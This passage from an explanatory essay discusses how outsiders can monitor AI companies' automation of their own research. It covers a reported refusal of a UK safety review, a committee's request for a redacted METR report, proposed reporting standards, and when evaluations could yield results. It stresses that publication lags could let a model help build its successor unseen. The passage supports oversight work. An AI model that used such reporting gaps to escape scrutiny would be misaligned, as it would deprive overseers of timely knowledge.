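Governments don't necessarily see more than METR does. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute. Ministers still describe the relationship as strong and say their AI Security Institute continues to test the most capable models before release.

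A committee of British MPs has asked for the unredacted METR report. On 4 December White refused on Anthropic's behalf, repeating that the details could help rivals. Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December, since a company can withhold something from publication and still show it to a committee. This would keep the details from rivals unless the committee leaked them. In the United States, the journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea.

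### Proposals for reporting

A law setting Amodei's speed limit would also have to specify how to measure speed. METR's estimates for Anthropic vary so much with the assumptions that a company could exceed a limit of 2 by one reasonable method and stay well below it by another.

For now, reporting is mostly voluntary. Anthropic says it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That pledge alone doesn't make their results comparable. Epoch AI's shared task list is a start toward comparable results, but Anthropic reports the share of work that AI leads, while OpenAI reports how often agents succeed alone.

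In its review of the February risk report, METR recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, which change before a risk becomes acute. In a progress report, METR (2025) also planned to assess each company periodically and combine the results into public reports on the whole industry. Combined figures would reveal less about any one company's methods, which would weaken the commercial argument for redaction. But combining the figures could also hide a company that was accelerating much faster than the rest.

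Chen, Zhu and Zheng propose a publication standard that matches each claim to the evidence it needs. A team claiming that its system got better would report results on tasks it never used for selection, and a team claiming that its improver got better would report a swap test. Journals and conferences could adopt the standard without any new law.

In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a minister promises that the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. The minister doesn't say whether they will cover automated research. To help settle the disagreement, a standard would have to cover at least the share of work at each automation level, research compute, staff numbers, and the date on which employees first got each internal model. That date is easy to report, and without it outsiders can't tell how long a model had been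 helping to build its successor before the public heard of the model.

### When the answers could come

The larger shadow evaluation could produce results by summer 2027, since each attempt takes about a week and new unpublished papers become available regularly around conference deadlines. The test of agents' own questions would probably take until autumn. Anthropic's index should also show by mid-2027 whether Claude leads most of the company's research, as Todd projects, but the result would be convincing only with an outside rating.

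The adjusted pace will take longer to measure. A second METR assessment in autumn 2027 would have two years of data since the apparent change in trend, enough to tell whether the pace keeps rising or rose only once. An undirected trial could start in the spring and finish by the end of the year if a company agreed to run it. Outsiders could try the small generation test in 2027. Clark's forecast of a model that trains its own successor from start to finish extends to about May 2028.

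Some forecasts put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher as early as February 2027, before any of these results are due. Publication adds a further delay, as when METR's review of Anthropic's mid-July models appeared on 5 November, almost four months later. If a company builds its next model in less time than that, the public will read about the current model only after it has helped build its replacement.
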